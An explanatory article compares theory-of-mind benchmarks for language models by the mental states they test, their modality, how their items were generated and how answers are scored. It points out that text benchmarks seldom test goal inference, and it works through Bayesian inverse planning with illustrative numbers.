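# Comparing theory-of-mind benchmarks for AI systems: what they test, in what form, and which leave out goals

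## What theory-of-mind benchmarks ask of a model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and goals to others, and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. A theory-of-mind benchmark is a set of test items that measures how well an AI system can do this. Each item consists of a scene, a question about it and the answer scored as correct. Many of the benchmarks that researchers now use to test large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, derive from experiments that psychologists designed for young children. The questions differ considerably between benchmarks.

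*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces its benchmark with a kitchen scene, slightly adapted here. A woman comes in, walks past a wine glass on the table, opens a cabinet, closes it without taking anything out and heads for the microwave, which has a cupcake inside. A tester could say that she wants a cupcake and ask where she thinks it is, or could instead ask what she is looking for.

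The belief question includes her goal, and the solver has to infer her belief. Since she is walking to the microwave, she presumably thinks the cupcake is in there. The goal question leaves out her goal, so to answer "a cupcake", a solver has to realise that she could see the wine glass and left it there, that she found nothing she wanted in the cabinet, and that the microwave holds something she has not yet seen. Goal inference means working out an unstated goal in this way, from what a person does and what they could see or know.

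### The mental states, in one errand

People make such inferences all day. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. The onlooker has attributed two kinds of mental state to her, a desire and a belief, and benchmarks cover several more.

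Suppose Maria walks to the corner shop at half past five because there is no milk at home. A belief is something she takes to be true, such as that the shop stays open until six. If the owner closed at five today, her belief is false because it does not match the world. The order of a belief is how deeply it nests. "Maria thinks the shop is open" is first-order, and "her brother thinks that Maria thinks the shop is open" is second-order. In these benchmarks, knowledge depends largely on access to information. Maria knows about the early closing if she has read the notice on the door or someone has told her, and a knowledge question asks whether she has had such access.

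Desire, goal and intention are harder to tell apart. A desire is something Maria wants, whether or not she acts on it. She may have wanted to live by the sea for years without ever looking at a house there. Her goal is what her actions are meant to bring about, which on this walk is having milk in the kitchen. An intention is a goal or an act she has committed to, usually with some plan, such as buying the milk at this shop before dinner.

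People who build or review benchmarks don't all divide theory of mind into the same categories. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field using ATOMS, a scheme with seven categories: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone sees or hears) and non-literal communication such as irony. ATOMS has no separate category for goals, so a question about what someone is trying to achieve may be classified under intentions or desires.

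A belief alone predicts very little about what someone will do. Knowing that Maria thinks the shop is open doesn't help us predict where she will go unless we also know that she wants something from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* says that, on the standard view, a mind-reader must be able to attribute at least beliefs and desires. Yet the most widely used test of theory of mind covers only beliefs.

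### The Sally-Anne test

Theory-of-mind testing began with goals. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who introduced the term in *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?*, thought that purpose or intention is the state people attribute to one another most widely. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah four short videos of an actor in a cage struggling to get at some bananas. They froze the last five seconds of each video and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that she understood that the actor wanted the bananas and assumed that he knew how to get them. They conceded that this experiment alone could not rule out more ordinary explanations, such as that she had met similar problems herself.

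Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned to beliefs in 1983, testing children aged three to nine. In their stories, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and the object is moved while he is away. The children had to point to where he would look for it when he returned. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds, according to the abstract reprinted on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page. Forgetting explains little of this, because only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten where the object was at first.

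Baron-Cohen and colleagues (1985) then simplified the task so that children with autism could take it, and their version became the standard one (Bloom and German, 2000). Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, where Sally falsely believes the marble is, but most children under three say the box. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, so that a child who has lost track of the story does not pass by luck.

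The test question already gives Sally's goal, which is to find her marble, so nobody taking the test has to work out why she came back. Wimmer and Perner had given another group of children a task closer to that, which has no counterpart in the Sally-Anne story. The children had to infer a deceptive plan from a conflict between two characters' goals. Those aged four to five recognised the lie 28% of the time, and those aged five to six did so 94% of the time.

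Bloom and German point out that the Sally-Anne task requires a child to follow two characters, grasp that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both the old place and the new one. For language models, the corresponding worry is state tracking, which means keeping an accurate record of where things are and who has seen or heard what. Psychologists built a control for the difficulty of the task itself. In Debbie Zaitchik's 1990 version, which The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes, Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball in its first location before Anne moves it, and the child predicts where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date, as Sally's belief is, but the child doesn't have to think about a mind to answer correctly.

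Perner and Wimmer added a second-order story in 1985. An ice-cream man tells John and Mary that he will be in the park all afternoon. Mary goes home. The man decides to move to the church and tells John, then meets Mary on the way and tells her too. The test question is where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The correct answer is the park, because John does not know that the man told Mary he was moving. Six- and seven-year-olds can answer this.

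### From children's stories to text files

A false-belief story can be told in a few plain sentences, and a computer program can generate thousands of them. In *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017) wrote templates with slots for people, objects and containers, in the style of the bAbi set of toy reasoning problems. They tested a neural network that stores the sentences of a story and learns which ones to consult. Even when the training stories had the same form as the test stories, the network's median accuracy was only about 55%.

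Their dataset had one question per story and stopped at first-order beliefs. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, went further on both counts. In a typical story Anne and Sally are in the kitchen and the milk is in the fridge; Sally leaves, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry. The model may then face any of four questions:

- Where was the milk at the beginning? (fridge)
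- Where is it really? (pantry)
- Where will Sally look for it? (fridge)
- Where does Anne think that Sally searches for it? (fridge)

In another version of the story, Anne then leaves and Sally comes back in. All containers are transparent, so Sally sees the milk and the third answer changes to the pantry. The fourth answer is still the fridge, because Anne does not know that Sally has been back. Adding a version in which Sally never leaves gives three kinds of story and twelve combinations of story and question. None of the four neural networks tested reached 95% accuracy, the study's threshold for success.

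Those were small networks that learned from thousands of practice stories. ToMi, a 2019 benchmark, refined the same approach. Researchers have since used it widely to test large language models, which are not first trained on practice stories. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study with the same title as the survey by Chen and colleagues, gave the Sally-Anne test to 11 models and to children aged seven to ten.

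### Four features for comparing benchmarks

A "theory-of-mind score" can come from tests that share almost no content. ToMi has 400 test questions about false beliefs in short written stories. AGENT has 960 test videos of animated characters pursuing objects, and the model has to rate how surprising the events are. A model could do well on either test and fail the other. There is also no agreed definition of machine theory of mind. Cuzzolin (2026) argues in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that researchers have mostly built partial models without first defining what a machine theory of mind would be.

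A model can score very differently on different questions about the same story. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes SimpleToM, a benchmark with questions about whether a character is likely to be aware of some fact, what the character will do, and how to judge that behaviour. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%. Leading models in the original SimpleToM study scored above 95% on awareness, below 50% on behaviour and below 25% on judgement.

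The difference matters when such a model is put to use. A household assistant watching the woman in the kitchen could keep a perfect record of which cabinets she has opened and what she must now believe about each, but wrongly infer that she wants the wine glass and bring it to her. A benchmark made up of belief questions would not have revealed this error, because every question would have stated what she wanted.

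To find out what a score covers, a reader can look at four features of the benchmark.

The concept tested is the mental state that the questions are about, which in the Sally-Anne test is a first-order false belief. Modality is the form of the input. Sally and Anne can be dolls on a table, characters in a video or names in a paragraph, and a text-only model can take only the last. The generation method is how the makers produced the items, whether by hand, by filling templates or with a more elaborate program. The evaluation format is how the model answers and what counts as a correct answer. For example, *ToMChallenges* (2023) presents the same Sally-Anne question in several forms, including a choice between A and B and an open question.

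In an appendix to their paper, Jin and colleagues compare eleven benchmarks on these features and on the size of their test sets. Seven use only text: ToMi, a set on epistemic reasoning (reasoning about who knows what), Adv-CSFB, BigToM, FANToM, Triangle COPA and Hi-ToM. BIB, AGENT and PHASE use video. Their own benchmark, MMToM-QA, uses both.

| Benchmark | Concepts tested | Test items | Modality | Generation | Evaluation |
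|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | False beliefs | 400 | Text | Templates | Multiple choice |
| Epistemic reasoning | Knowledge, beliefs | 2,000 | Text | Templates | True or false |
| Adv-CSFB | False beliefs | 183 | Text | By hand | Multiple choice, filling in blanks |
| BigToM | Beliefs | 5,000 | Text | Procedural | Question answering |
| FANToM | Facts and beliefs | 4,807 | Text | Procedural | Question answering |
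| Triangle COPA | Social interaction | 100 | Text | By hand | Multiple choice |
| Hi-ToM | Higher-order beliefs | 600 | Text | Procedural | Question answering, partly multiple choice |
| BIB | Goal preferences, efficient actions, constraints, instrumental actions | 5,000 | Video | Procedural | Surprise rating |
| AGENT | Goal preferences, efficient actions, unobserved constraints, cost-reward trade-offs | 960 | Video | Procedural | Surprise rating |
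| PHASE | Goals, relationships | 100 | Video | Procedural | Multiple choice |
| MMToM-QA | Beliefs, goals | 600 | Text and video | Procedural | Multiple choice |

The word "goal" appears only in the last four rows, all of which involve video, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the commonly used text sets do not evaluate goal inference. The labels are coarse. "Procedural" covers both FANToM, whose conversations a language model wrote, and MMToM-QA, whose videos come from a household simulator. "Beliefs" is an incomplete description of BigToM, which also involves percepts and desires, according to Chen and colleagues.

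The table also shows the field as it was in 2024, and the field has grown since. ToMBench, a text benchmark from the same year, covers every ATOMS category except percepts. MOMENTS, a set of questions about videos, covers all seven. *CogToM* (2026) contains 46 tasks and 8,513 items, which cover lies and hidden emotions as well as the usual misplaced objects. *CoMMET* (2026) nonetheless found that existing benchmarks relied mainly on text and covered a limited range of mental states. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026) adds that most of them use a single scene, so they do not test how a person's mental states change from one situation to the next.

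## Finding out which mental state a question tests

A label such as "beliefs" in a comparison table is too coarse to show what a model had to do to earn its score. The benchmark's own items show it better, and a reader can check each one in three steps:

1. List what the text gives, including anything the question itself gives away.
2. Name what the question asks for.
3. Work out what a solver has to infer to get from the first to the second.

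The third step is needed because a question's wording can mislead readers about which mental state it tests. The answer to "Where will Sally look for her marble?" depends on where she believes it is, although the question mentions only what she will do.

### Four items, step by step

The ToMi, Hi-ToM and FANToM items below are short invented examples in the style of those benchmarks. The fourth item is a real one.

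ToMi's stories come from templates. In one example, Emma and Oliver are in the kitchen, and the lettuce is in the drawer. Emma leaves, and Oliver moves the lettuce to the basket. The test question is "Where will Emma look for the lettuce?" The story states every location and every coming and going. As in the Sally-Anne test, the question states the character's goal, which here is to find the lettuce. The item tests a first-order false belief, because a solver has to notice that Emma left before the move and answer with the place where she last saw the lettuce.

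A Hi-ToM story has more characters and more moves. Suppose Anne, Ben and Carla are in the kitchen with a melon in the red box. Carla leaves. Ben moves the melon to the blue box and leaves too. Anne moves it to the green box. The questions then go deeper one level at a time:

- Where is the melon? (green)
- Where does Anne think the melon is? (green)
- Where does Anne think Ben thinks it is? (blue)
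- Where does Anne think Ben thinks Carla thinks it is? (red)

You can get all of these right mechanically by finding the last moment when all the characters named in the question were in the kitchen and reporting where the melon was then. Deeper nesting requires more state tracking, but the mental state is still a belief about a location. Real Hi-ToM stories are harder than this one because, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* describes, the characters also talk to each other and sometimes lie, in public or in private. A solver then has to remember who told whom what and who else heard it. It never has to work out why a character lied, since the question is always where someone thinks the object is.

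Each Hi-ToM story has five questions, from order 0 (where the object really is) to order 4. Each question has 15 options, so guessing would score about 6.7%. *HI-TOM* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines higher-order reasoning as third-order and above, so only two of the five questions qualify. An overall Hi-ToM score combines those two with the lower-order questions, including the order-0 question.

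FANToM replaces the moving object with a conversation. Linda, Marcus and Priya are chatting when Priya goes out to take a phone call. While she is gone, Linda tells Marcus that her sister is getting married in July. Priya comes back and they talk about lunch. Which of the three know when the wedding is? The text gives every line of the conversation and shows who was there for it. To work out who knows this fact, a solver has to find the line about the wedding, check who heard it, and check that nobody repeated it after Priya came back. The answer is Linda and Marcus.

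The epistemic-reasoning set in *Exploring RoBERTa's theory of mind through textual entailment*, Cohen's 2021 course project at Stanford, has no story. Each question pairs two sentences, and the model must judge whether the second follows from the first. If John thinks that Ann knows there is milk in the fridge, it follows that John thinks there is milk in the fridge. This doesn't follow if John knows that Ann thinks there is milk in the fridge. The model has to understand the verbs "know" and "think", but it doesn't have to track who was present for what. People can only know what is true, so if John thinks Ann knows the milk is there, he must think so too. But people can think things that are false, so John can know what Ann thinks without agreeing with her.

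Cohen tested RoBERTa-large, a language model already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model treated nearly every verb as if it were "know", correctly rejecting the step from "Michael thinks that X" to "X" in only 0.6% of cases. Further training on simple examples raised this to 100%, but the model then seemed to answer "no" whenever a verb like "think" appeared, even where the right answer was "yes".

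Researchers disagree on whether telling fact, belief and knowledge apart is part of theory of mind. Cohen presents it as theory of mind. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), who built KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions that test this skill, treat it as something more basic that research on theory of mind has overlooked.

### What a false belief adds to a knowledge question

A knowledge question about a story, like the FANToM one, tests only whether a character had access to a piece of information. A false-belief question tests this too, but the character's belief must also differ from reality. In the conversation above, Priya doesn't have a false belief about the date of the wedding, because she has no belief about it at all. Suppose instead that Linda had said "June" while Priya was still in the room, and corrected it to July after Priya left. Priya would then wrongly believe that the wedding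 is in June. To say when she thinks it is, a solver has to work out what she heard and keep that date separate from the true one.

In 2024, Chani Jung and colleagues annotated stories from ToMi and FANToM with what each character perceives. Their results suggest that models may correctly identify who perceived what and still struggle to infer what each character therefore believes.

A system can also pass a false-belief test by always picking the old location. A benchmark can detect this only if it includes true-belief stories, where the character sees the change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, built the GridToM dataset, which pairs false-belief stories with true-belief ones. Its 1,296 short videos, each with a text description, show two characters moving between three rooms on a simple grid. A closed door blocks the main character's view in the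 false-belief version, and the door is open in the true-belief version.

Given both video and text, GPT-4o answered 100% of the first-order false-belief questions correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones, where guessing would have scored 50%. Given only the text, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% and 0%. Human participants scored 99.9% on both kinds. Li and colleagues attribute the models' failure to over-reliance on patterns learned from false-belief tasks, which seems right. Another model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, answered every first-order question of both kinds correctly from the text, so the stories themselves are not the obstacle. A test with only first-order false-belief questions would have given all three models perfect scores.

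### The seven categories of ATOMS

After working out what an item requires, a reader can name it using ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space), the usual set of categories. Cindy Beaudoin and colleagues published ATOMS in 2020 after reviewing studies of children up to the age of five. The table below gives a typical task for each category. It follows two later papers that apply ATOMS to AI, *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) and *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025).

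| Category | What it covers | A typical task for children |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | What someone takes to be true | Predicting where a person will look for an object that has moved unseen |
| Intentions | What someone has committed to doing | Completing an action that an adult tried and failed to carry out |
| Desires | What someone wants, with or without a commitment to act | Recognising that another person's tastes differ from one's own |
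| Emotions | What someone feels | Recognising that a person is hiding a feeling |
| Knowledge | What someone has or has not found out | Linking what a person has seen to what they know |
| Percepts | What someone sees or hears | Saying how something looks from another person's position |
| Non-literal communication | What someone means when the words mean something else | Recognising sarcasm, a white lie or a social gaffe |

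Ma and colleagues used the scheme to code 21 benchmarks and tasks. They split beliefs into first-order and higher-order, split intentions into those behind actions and those behind communication, and marked every category each benchmark covers. They found that beliefs and intentions are covered most. They also complain that most benchmarks mix several mental states without making clear which ones are being tested, so any coding is partly a matter of judgement.

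Questions about goals, for example, are hard to classify because goals have no category of their own. Ma and colleagues marked the video benchmarks BIB and AGENT as testing both intentions and desires.

Cohen's epistemic-reasoning set is also hard to place in ATOMS. Its sentences are full of verbs like "know", but the ATOMS knowledge category is largely about how people come to know things or fail to. Most of Cohen's items test only what follows from saying that someone knows or thinks something, which may be why Ma and colleagues coded the set under beliefs alone.

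### Why comparison tables disagree

Authors who compare benchmarks usually do so to show what their own adds, and they choose their columns accordingly. MMToM-QA, the household benchmark by Jin and colleagues, has 300 questions about beliefs and 300 about what a person is trying to get. An appendix table in the GridToM paper, by Li and colleagues, lists it under first-order true and false belief. The caption restricts the table to first- and second-order belief tasks, but a reader who skips it will wrongly conclude that MMToM-QA has no questions about goals.

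The same table lists Hi-ToM as testing only first-order beliefs, which looks like a plain mistake. Hi-ToM's questions go up to the fourth order, and the caption doesn't explain the omission, because second-order beliefs are within its scope.

Triangle COPA's items describe abstract shapes that behave like people. Jin and colleagues list its subject matter, "social interaction", while Ma and colleagues list the mental states it tests, action intentions and emotions. Both descriptions are fair, but someone looking for questions about what a character is trying to do would notice Triangle COPA only in the second table.

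A fourth comparison appears in *SOMI-TOM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark set in the game Minecraft. The comparison adds columns for the number of characters and the relationships between them, because the new benchmark has several characters who help or obstruct each other.

| Benchmark | Ma and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
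|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | First- and higher-order beliefs | False beliefs | First- and second-order false beliefs | First- and second-order beliefs |
| Hi-ToM | First- and higher-order beliefs | Higher-order beliefs | First-order true and false beliefs | Higher-order beliefs |
| FANToM | Not listed | Facts and beliefs | Not listed | Beliefs, information tracking |
| Epistemic reasoning | First- and higher-order beliefs | Knowledge, beliefs | Not listed | Knowledge, beliefs |
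| Triangle COPA | Action intentions, emotions | Social interaction | Not listed | Social interaction |
| MMToM-QA | Not listed | Beliefs, goals | First-order true and false beliefs | Beliefs, goals |

Jin and Fan use nearly identical labels, but Chuanyang Jin is an author of both papers, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Despite the shared author, the two tables give different numbers of test items for PHASE, a video benchmark. One lists 100 and the other 500, perhaps because one of them counts only the videos held back for testing.

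Later authors also reuse entries from earlier tables. Sarıtaş and colleagues extended the table by Ma and colleagues and changed the entries they thought were wrong. They left Triangle COPA and the epistemic-reasoning set unchanged, and added FANToM under both beliefs and knowledge. This classification of FANToM agrees with the audit of the wedding conversation. Jin and colleagues misattribute the epistemic-reasoning set to "Hewitt and Cohen". Its paper lists Michael Cohen as the only author and names John Hewitt as his mentor on the course.

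When two tables differ, readers need to check at least one item of every question type in the original paper. MMToM-QA, for example, has seven types, and a reader who checked only one item, from one of the three belief types, would get the same impression that the GridToM table gives.

### Asking the model to write out the beliefs

The audit shows what a solver has to work out, but a right answer doesn't prove that the model worked it out. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box and still be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob didn't see the move, so he should think Alice also believes the ball is in the box. A benchmark that asks only where Bob will look cannot detect this error.

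Their benchmark makes the model set out the beliefs themselves. It uses 895 short stories from ToMBench, and the work has two stages. In the first, the model reads a story and lists the facts it narrates, then what each character believes about the world, then what characters believe about each other's beliefs. In the second, it receives a finished list and labels every entry in seven ways:

- the order of the belief
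- whether it is true
- whether the information is private, shared or public
- whether the story states it or leaves it to be inferred
- what it is about, such as a location, an emotion or a desire
- how the character came by it, for example by seeing or by being told
- whether something special applies, such as deception

The reference lists contain 22,343 entries in all. The score for the first stage is F1, which combines the share of the model's entries that match the reference list with the share of the reference list that the model found.

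Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best first-stage score, 61.6%, among the models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. It scored much higher on narrated facts (78.5%) than on first-order beliefs (52.9%). In the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall accuracy, 86.0%, but some of the seven labels were much harder than others. The best model got the order of belief right 97% of the time. No model scored above 75% on whether information was private, shared or public, and always choosing the most common label would have scored 50%. The gap was widest in the classic false-belief stories, where Mistral Large labelled the order correctly in 100% of cases and the sharing of information in 56%. The models had little trouble recognising nested beliefs but much more trouble identifying who has access to what information, which the ToMi, Hi-ToM and FANToM items depend on.

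Bawatneh and colleagues also gave the models ToMBench's ordinary questions about the same stories. Gemma 3 27B ranked second of the nine models at writing out characters' beliefs and last at answering the questions. Conversely, some models answered every question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event that happened in their absence.

The first-stage percentages need caution because they depend on two language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and it scored only 72.9% against human-written lists for 21 other stories. GPT-5 checks which entries match. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B, which agrees less well with human judges, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. The order of the models hardly changed, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the percentages.

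OmniToM gives desires and intentions a single label, and a story may state them outright. In one of the paper's examples, the story says that Xiao Hong wants to move to a bigger office that her colleague Xiao Li occupies, so a model earns credit for copying this down. In the hinting stories, characters convey what they want only indirectly, so a model has to infer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1% in the first stage on the hinting stories, compared with 71.6% on the false-belief stories.

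## What a question must contain to test goal inference

In the hinting stories, a solver infers what characters want from what they say. More often, the solver must infer a goal from actions alone, as with the woman who walks past the wine glass towards the microwave. Actions depend on beliefs as well as goals, so an item can ask about a goal without giving enough information to determine it. Inverse planning, a theory of how people infer goals from actions, helps identify the missing information.

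### Planning in reverse

People plan by choosing actions based on their goals and beliefs. For example, someone who wants a cupcake and thinks there is one in the microwave walks to the microwave. Inverse planning means inferring those goals and beliefs from the actions. The observer considers several possible goals and beliefs, estimates how likely the observed actions would be under each, and favours those that make the actions sensible.

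Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, built a mathematical model of this. They began with the simple case in which the person can see everything, so that only the goal is unknown. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

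The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person moved. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if she had that goal. To calculate the likelihood, the model finds the shortest route to each goal and assumes that people usually, but not always, take short routes. A parameter called β controls how often they do. With β at 2, which suited the data from the first experiment, a move that saves one step is about seven times as likely as the alternative.

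In that experiment, 16 people watched "aliens" cross a maze containing three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. While an alien was going round a solid wall, on the shortest route to both A and B, people rated A and B about equally. If the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, people rated B lower much earlier, because the evidence an action gives about a goal depends on what else the alien could have done.

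The assumption that people see everything fails in a kitchen full of closed cabinets. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, therefore added beliefs to the model, and Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, developed it further. Jin and colleagues use a compact version for MMToM-QA, which in slightly adapted notation is

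$$P(g, b^{t} \mid s^{1:t}, a^{1:t}) \propto P(g)\,P(b^{0}) \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(a^{\tau} \mid g, b^{\tau})\,P(b^{\tau} \mid b^{\tau-1}, s^{\tau})$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $g$ is the goal, such as having a cupcake.
- $b^{t}$ is what the person believes at step $t$, expressed as probabilities. She might think it 70% likely that the cupcake is in the microwave.
- $s^{1:t}$ are the states of the world from step 1 to step $t$, including where she and the objects are, and $a^{1:t}$ are her actions over the same steps.
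- The bar $\mid$ means "given", and $\propto$ means "proportional to". An observer calculates the right-hand side for every pair of goal and belief, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1.
- $P(g)$ and $P(b^{0})$ are the priors for her goal and for her belief at the start.
- $\prod$ means "multiply together", here over every step $\tau$ from 1 to $t$.
- $P(a^{\tau} \mid g, b^{\tau})$ is the likelihood of her action at step $\tau$, if she had this goal and this belief.
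- $P(b^{\tau} \mid b^{\tau-1}, s^{\tau})$ is the belief update. It describes how her previous belief changes with what she can now see.

Strictly, an observer should add up the results for all the beliefs the person being observed might have held along the way. Jin and colleagues simplify this by estimating a single belief for each past step.

### A worked example

Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants a cupcake, a wine glass or a salmon, and each is equally likely at first. She walks past a wine glass in plain view and goes to the microwave. She opens it, sees a cupcake and closes it without taking anything. The likelihoods below are made up for illustration.

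| | Cupcake | Wine glass | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of walking past the glass to the microwave | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability after that | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Likelihood of closing the microwave and taking nothing | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability after that | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.87 |

The third row comes from multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood, which gives 0.2, 0.033 and 0.2, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.433. The same calculation on the third and fourth rows gives the last row.

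The table shows only goals, but the likelihoods also depend on beliefs. If she wanted the glass, she probably wouldn't walk past it, because she can see where it is. She hasn't yet seen a cupcake or a salmon, and either could be in the microwave. When she opens the door, she learns that there is a cupcake inside and no salmon, so if she wants the salmon, she will close the door and look elsewhere.

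The 0.5 for the wine glass is debatable, since someone who wants a glass has no use for a cupcake either. Raising it to 0.9 would still leave the salmon at 0.82.

Her most probable goal is therefore something she hasn't found. A solver who assumes people want whatever is in the container they open would answer "cupcake". Jin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V makes this mistake.

The answer to a question with two options depends only on how likely one is relative to the other. After the walk to the microwave, the cupcake is favoured over the wine glass by six to one, so the question has a clear answer. If the scene ran on for a few seconds, until she closed the door, the glass would lead by five to three and neither option would explain her behaviour well, so the same options would make a poor question.

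People do infer goals that are absent from the scene. In the 2017 study by Baker and colleagues, a student looking for lunch can see a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. A Mexican truck sometimes comes to campus but isn't there that day. The 16 participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

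Across 73 such scenarios, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version that assumed the student knew every truck's location, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A third model used only cues from his movement, such as which truck he walked towards. Its correlation for beliefs was close to the full model's (0.77), but its correlation for desires was the lowest of the three (0.62). An item whose answer is the thing the person walks towards would not reveal the third model's weakness on desires.

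The method also assumes that people act rationally. Baker and colleagues excluded five more scenarios from the analysis because no combination of beliefs and desires made the student's route rational. A benchmark item with a route like that would have no correct answer.

### Where the likelihoods come from

In a small maze, a planning algorithm can calculate how likely each move is given each goal. A furnished apartment has too many objects and possible actions for this to be practical, so recent systems use language models instead.

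Jin and colleagues built BIP-ALM alongside MMToM-QA. It describes the scene, a candidate goal and the person's estimated belief to a language model, then records the probability that the model assigns to the action the person took. It repeats this for each candidate goal and compares the probabilities. Jin and colleagues first train the language model on simulated household activity. They acknowledge that its estimates are sometimes wrong, because language models sometimes plan badly.

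In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) use large models, with up to 405 billion parameters, without training them for the task. They train a small model instead, measure how training changes its probability for each action, and apply the same change to the large model. If training doubles the small model's probability for "open the microwave", the large model's probability for it doubles too, before the system rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

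In both systems, the question supplies the candidate goals. The system in Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, has the language model propose them as well and estimate the likelihoods. The system then applies Bayes' rule outside the model, using ordinary arithmetic.

One test by Gelpí and colleagues resembles the food-truck study. A diner walks past a Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one that is not yet in view, then sees it, turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the diner probably prefers Japanese food. If it was open, the same walk suggests no firm preference. Their system, using GPT-4o, gave "prefers Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican" a probability of 48.4% when the restaurant was closed and 0.3% when it was open. When they asked GPT-4o directly, it gave 1.2% and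 1.9%, so whether the restaurant was open made almost no difference to its answer.

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a formal description of the situation, including the rules and what the person can see, and a planning program calculates the likelihoods from it. This helps when the rules are unfamiliar. In one of the paper's mazes a key opens doors of its own colour, and in another it opens only doors of a different colour, so picking up a red key is evidence for different goals in the two mazes.

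A model can pass a goal question without reasoning in any of these ways. For someone choosing a benchmark, the formula is more useful for checking its items, because it shows what information an answer depends on.

### One action, two unknowns

Richardson, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, compare inferring a belief and a desire from behaviour to solving one equation with two unknowns. Suppose there is no wine glass on the table this time, and the woman opens the microwave. She may want a cupcake and think there is one inside, or want a glass and think there is one inside. With made-up numbers again, the likelihood of opening the microwave might be:

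| | Thinks it holds a cupcake | Thinks it holds a glass |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a cupcake | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Wants a glass | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the four combinations of goal and belief were equally probable before she moved, her move raises the probability of each matching combination from 0.25 to 0.43 and lowers the probability of each of the other two to 0.07. The observer has learned that her goal and belief probably match, but the probability that she wants a cupcake is still 0.5.

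How much someone wants a thing can also trade off against how confident they are of finding it. In an example from the 2011 paper by Baker and colleagues, Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been nearly sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a library book due tomorrow, he may have come only to use the drop box.

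A test can avoid this problem by giving the solver one of the two unknowns. MMToM-QA's belief questions give the goal, with wording such as "If Elizabeth has been trying to get a bottle of wine". One type of goal question gives the belief instead. In one example, Mark doesn't think there is a water glass in the cabinet he is approaching, and the solver must choose whether he wants a water glass or a cupcake. The correct answer is the cupcake. In the microwave table, telling the solver that she thinks there is a cupcake inside would raise the probability that she wants one from 0.5 to 0.86.

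An observer can infer a character's belief from the scene even if it isn't stated. For example, if a wine glass is in plain view, the observer can assume that the woman knows where it is.

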